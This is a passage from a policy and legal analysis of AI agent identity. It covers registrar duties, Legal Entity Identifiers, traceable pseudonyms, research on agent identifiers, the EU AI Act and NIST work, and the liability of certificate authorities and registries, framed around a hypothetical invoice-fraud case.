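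The manufacturer needs a duty it can enforce, but a victim may be unable to rely on this one. In *Balsam v. Tucows* (2010), Daniel Balsam had won more than a million dollars from the company behind a flood of spam but couldn't collect it. Balsam then sued Tucows, the registrar whose privacy service was listed in the domain's records. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because Balsam was not a party to ICANN's contract and the contract wasn't meant to benefit people in Balsam's position.

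#### The European rules

Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires member states to make domain registries and registrars collect accurate and complete registration data, publish their procedures for verifying it, and answer justified requests for access within 72 hours. Registries and registrars must also publish data that isn't personal, which should include the names of companies that own domains.

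The verification may add little to ICANN's rules. The directive's introductory text recommends checking at least one means of contact, which registrars of generic domains already do. It encourages stronger methods, such as electronic identity cards, but does not require them. The fraudster can also register as a private individual to keep a name out of public view. National laws may be stricter, but the European Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to pass theirs by the deadline of 17 October 2024.

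A justified request could still help the manufacturer, since it might produce the name on file in three days instead of a month. If the name is false, the manufacturer will at least find out sooner, and the registrar's payment records may then be more useful than its registration data.

### Legal Entity Identifiers

Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) are the 20-character organisation codes that ANS can record. Financial regulators introduced them after having trouble in the 2008 crisis working out which companies owed money to which. An issuer checks each applicant against official sources such as the company register, and the holder has to renew the record every year. A nonprofit, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, supervises the issuers and publishes all the records for free.

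The last two characters let software catch typing errors. The software replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and reads the whole code as one long number N. A correctly formed code satisfies

```
N mod 97 = 1
```

which means that dividing N by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. A single mistyped character almost always breaks the rule.

The calculation doesn't detect a stolen code, because LEIs are public. The fraudster could copy the supplier's code into the registration for supplier-billing.example, and the code would be valid. The registration authority would have to confirm that the supplier had approved the use of its code. The foundation's verifiable LEI system has offered a way to do this since 2022. An organisation receives a signed credential tied to a key it controls, and can issue further credentials to people who act for it. A registration authority could ask the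 applicant to sign with the organisation's key.

Courtney and colleagues suggest that a scoring service could also use the LEI to combine a company's history across all its domains. An ANS record normally follows a domain, so a company that moves to a new one would otherwise lose its reputation. The service would also link a badly behaved agent to the company's other agents, as long as the company used its LEI everywhere.

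A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) can be traced to a company, but that company may have no money. The "Stripe, Inc" that Ian Carroll set up in Kentucky could probably have obtained one. LEI records list parent companies that include the holder in their accounts, but not necessarily the individuals who ultimately own it. Hobbyists generally can't get an LEI, so a registry that required one would exclude many of the people who publish free tools.

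### Pseudonyms that a court can trace

Ihsanullah lets owners give their agents meaningless domain names and stay hidden until a victim goes to the registrar or the courts. Suppose the fraudster's agent has a DNSid record that names supplier-billing.example. The manufacturer's lawyers would ask the registrar for the owner's details. If the registrar refused, they would seek a court order, perhaps in a country where neither company does business. If they won, they would receive whatever the owner had typed into the registration form. The DNSid record would have saved them little work, because they already knew which domain the agent used. The record would help more if the agent had run on a hosting company's domain and a different owner had signed for it, or if the domain had since changed hands.

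The privacy objection is that a government could also use a court order to expose someone who runs an agent to publish criticism of officials or to research a medical condition. Courts in some countries would protect that person, but courts in others would not.

Tracing also tends to work best against ordinary people with a domain and a credit card, because careful criminals give false details. A rule that every agent must be traceable would therefore reduce the privacy of honest users more than that of fraudsters, unless registrars checked identities much more strictly. Stricter checks would catch more fraudsters, but they would also create larger stores of identity documents that could be stolen.

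Ihsanullah's draft limits some of the exposure. It requires personal details to stay out of the DNS record and advises owners who use a public log to write as little in it as possible, because even the timing of entries can reveal patterns. It also recommends encrypted DNS, because looking up a record can show which agents are dealing with each other. Participation is voluntary, so each company can decide when to insist on a traceable owner, which seems better than one rule for every agent on the internet.

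Another option is to prove to a website that a real person is behind an account without revealing who it is. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes credentials that do this. A site could use them to stop one operator from opening a thousand accounts. They would not help the manufacturer recover its money, because nobody would know whom to sue.

### Research on agent identifiers

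AI governance researchers began asking for agent identifiers before most of these specifications existed. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. An investigator could use it to learn whom to contact after an incident or how to have a faulty system shut down. The researchers think identifiers are most justified where a system can have large effects, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

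ANS and DNSid identify something broader than a single running copy of an agent. If the supplier runs a thousand copies of its invoicing agent, all of them may share one ANS name and version number. The manufacturer would know which company to complain to, but the supplier would need its own logs to find the copy that went wrong. Identifying every copy publicly would help investigators, but it would also make a particular user's activity easier to follow.

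*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one part of agent infrastructure, which it defines as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that influence how they interact with the world. This infrastructure would have three jobs: attributing actions to agents, users or others; shaping agents' interactions; and detecting and repairing harm.

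They separate three attribution tools that designs in this field often combine. Identity binding ties an agent or its actions to a legal identity. Certification provides evidence about an agent's behaviour or properties. An agent ID distinguishes one instance from another and can carry the identity and certification information. A fraudster can pass a Gold check in ANS because the check requires neither identity binding nor certification of the agent's behaviour.

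The plan also includes ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. These could matter more to the manufacturer than knowing the fraudster's name. If its bank holds a first payment to a new account for a day, the manufacturer may get its money back without finding the fraudster.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) deals with whether anybody authorised the agent to act. It extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, and uses three signed tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third records which powers the user has delegated to the agent. The supplier could then check that an employee of the manufacturer had allowed its agent to order boxes up to a certain value, which a signed request under Web Bot Auth doesn't show.

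*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents, which were far from meeting these proposals. Most had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI to the people and websites they dealt with. Research also provides little evidence that identifiers reduce fraud or speed up investigations, because hardly anyone has deployed them widely enough to measure their effects.

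### Whether the law requires an identity

Courtney and colleagues argue that regulators are moving toward their position. They cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and a NIST request for comments on agent security, and conclude that both "point toward mandatory verifiable agent identity".

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50* as of July 2026, requires developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It also requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI-generated content. It doesn't require an agent to have a name, a key or a certificate, or to identify itself to another machine.

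Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, three months after the ANS draft, come closer. Under them, agents that deal with people should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, partly for the sake of accountability. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, points out that the guidelines go beyond the Act's literal text by covering agents that are capable of interacting with people, not only systems "intended" to do so. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, so a developer could challenge the wider reading.

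Under the guidelines, if the purchasing agent emails a clerk at the supplier, it should say that it is an AI acting for the manufacturer. If it exchanges data only with the supplier's invoicing agent and no person is meant to see the output, the guidelines don't apply. Even when they do apply, a sentence in the email is enough to disclose the manufacturer's name and no cryptographic proof is required, so the fraudster's agent could write the same sentence.

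The duty falls on the agent's developer, and regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching it. The fine would not compensate the manufacturer.

#### NIST's work

NIST is asking more directly about verifiable identity but hasn't required anything. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project in February. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify and audit agents and how to prevent someone from later denying an action (non-repudiation). One aim is to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who gave it authority to act, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

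The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of them and begun a series of blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the responsible NIST centre (NCCoE), still describes only a potential project and invites comments on a rolling basis. The centre's work focuses on how organisations manage agents with existing identity standards, which falls far short of a legal requirement for every agent on the internet.

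NIST's guidance can still become binding in practice if government departments or large companies write it into their contracts. A supplier that wanted their business would then have to follow it, but this would do little about anyone with no contract to win or keep.

### What operators already owe

The law can deal with most agents without creating a new kind of legal person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A manufacturer therefore can't escape an order just because its agent placed it without asking.

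A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The customer knew whose website it was, so nobody had to trace an operator. In the WorkOS incident, the law might well have made the researcher answerable, but WorkOS did not know whom to hold responsible until the researcher wrote.

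From 9 December 2026, new European rules on defective products will require member states to treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without proof of fault. Individuals can claim compensation under these rules for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A company that paid a false invoice will have to rely on contract or fraud law instead.

### The duties of those who vouch

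When the fraudster has disappeared, the manufacturer may try to recover its losses from the organisations that vouched for the fraudster. Those organisations mostly owe duties to other organisations, such as browser makers and ICANN, and a victim can usually recover little money from them.

Certificate authorities face the strictest supervision. Browser makers require an outside audit at least once a year, and an authority that breaks the rules has to explain itself publicly or risk removal from browsers. Audits catch some failures, but DigiNotar had passed its audits before its 2011 break-in. The CA/Browser Forum's rules let an authority that followed them disclaim liability beyond what its own policies promise. An authority that broke them may still try to limit what it owes, but the guidelines for Extended Validation certificates don't allow a limit below $2,000 per victim for each certificate.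 With that limit, a company that lost $50,000 might recover only 4% of it.

In the EU, the regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, gives victims a stronger claim. A trust service provider, a category that includes many certificate authorities, is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaching its duties under the regulation. The victim normally has to prove fault, but a provider with official "qualified" status has to disprove it. Qualified providers also undergo an audit at least every two years. Providers can still limit their liability by announcing the limits in advance.

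None of this helps if the authority correctly certified that the fraudster controlled supplier-billing.example.

Domain registrars answer mainly to ICANN, which can suspend or end their accreditation. *Balsam* shows that this oversight may do little for a victim. US trademark law also protects a registrar from damages for registering a name for someone else, unless the registrar acted in bad faith to profit from it. NIS2 adds public supervision in Europe, though it leaves penalties for poor registration data to national law.

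Agent registries have the fewest specific duties. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from liability for what other people publish on it, which would probably cover a registry that only lists entries. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content or removes it promptly after finding out. A detailed complaint from the supplier can therefore take away the registry's defense that it didn't know.

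The same act contains a useful model for identifying publishers. Online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, payment account and any company registration number. They must also make their best efforts to check that the information is reliable, and suspend traders who don't correct errors. Small marketplaces are exempt, and the rule doesn't cover sales between businesses, so it wouldn't protect the manufacturer. A registry could voluntarily apply the same rule to agents that take payments and exempt free tools.

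ANS would add a registration authority, which Courtney and colleagues compare to a notary, but its legal duties are still unclear. Each log entry records which of the authority's systems made the check, so if an intruder takes over one system, auditors can find every registration it approved. But the private certificate authority works under its own policy, outside the CA/Browser Forum's limits, and the April draft defers the question of who is responsible for its root certificates to a later paper. Before companies release large payments because an ANS check succeeded, the operators should publish who audits them, how much they will pay for a careless registration, and whether someone who isn't their customer can claim that money.
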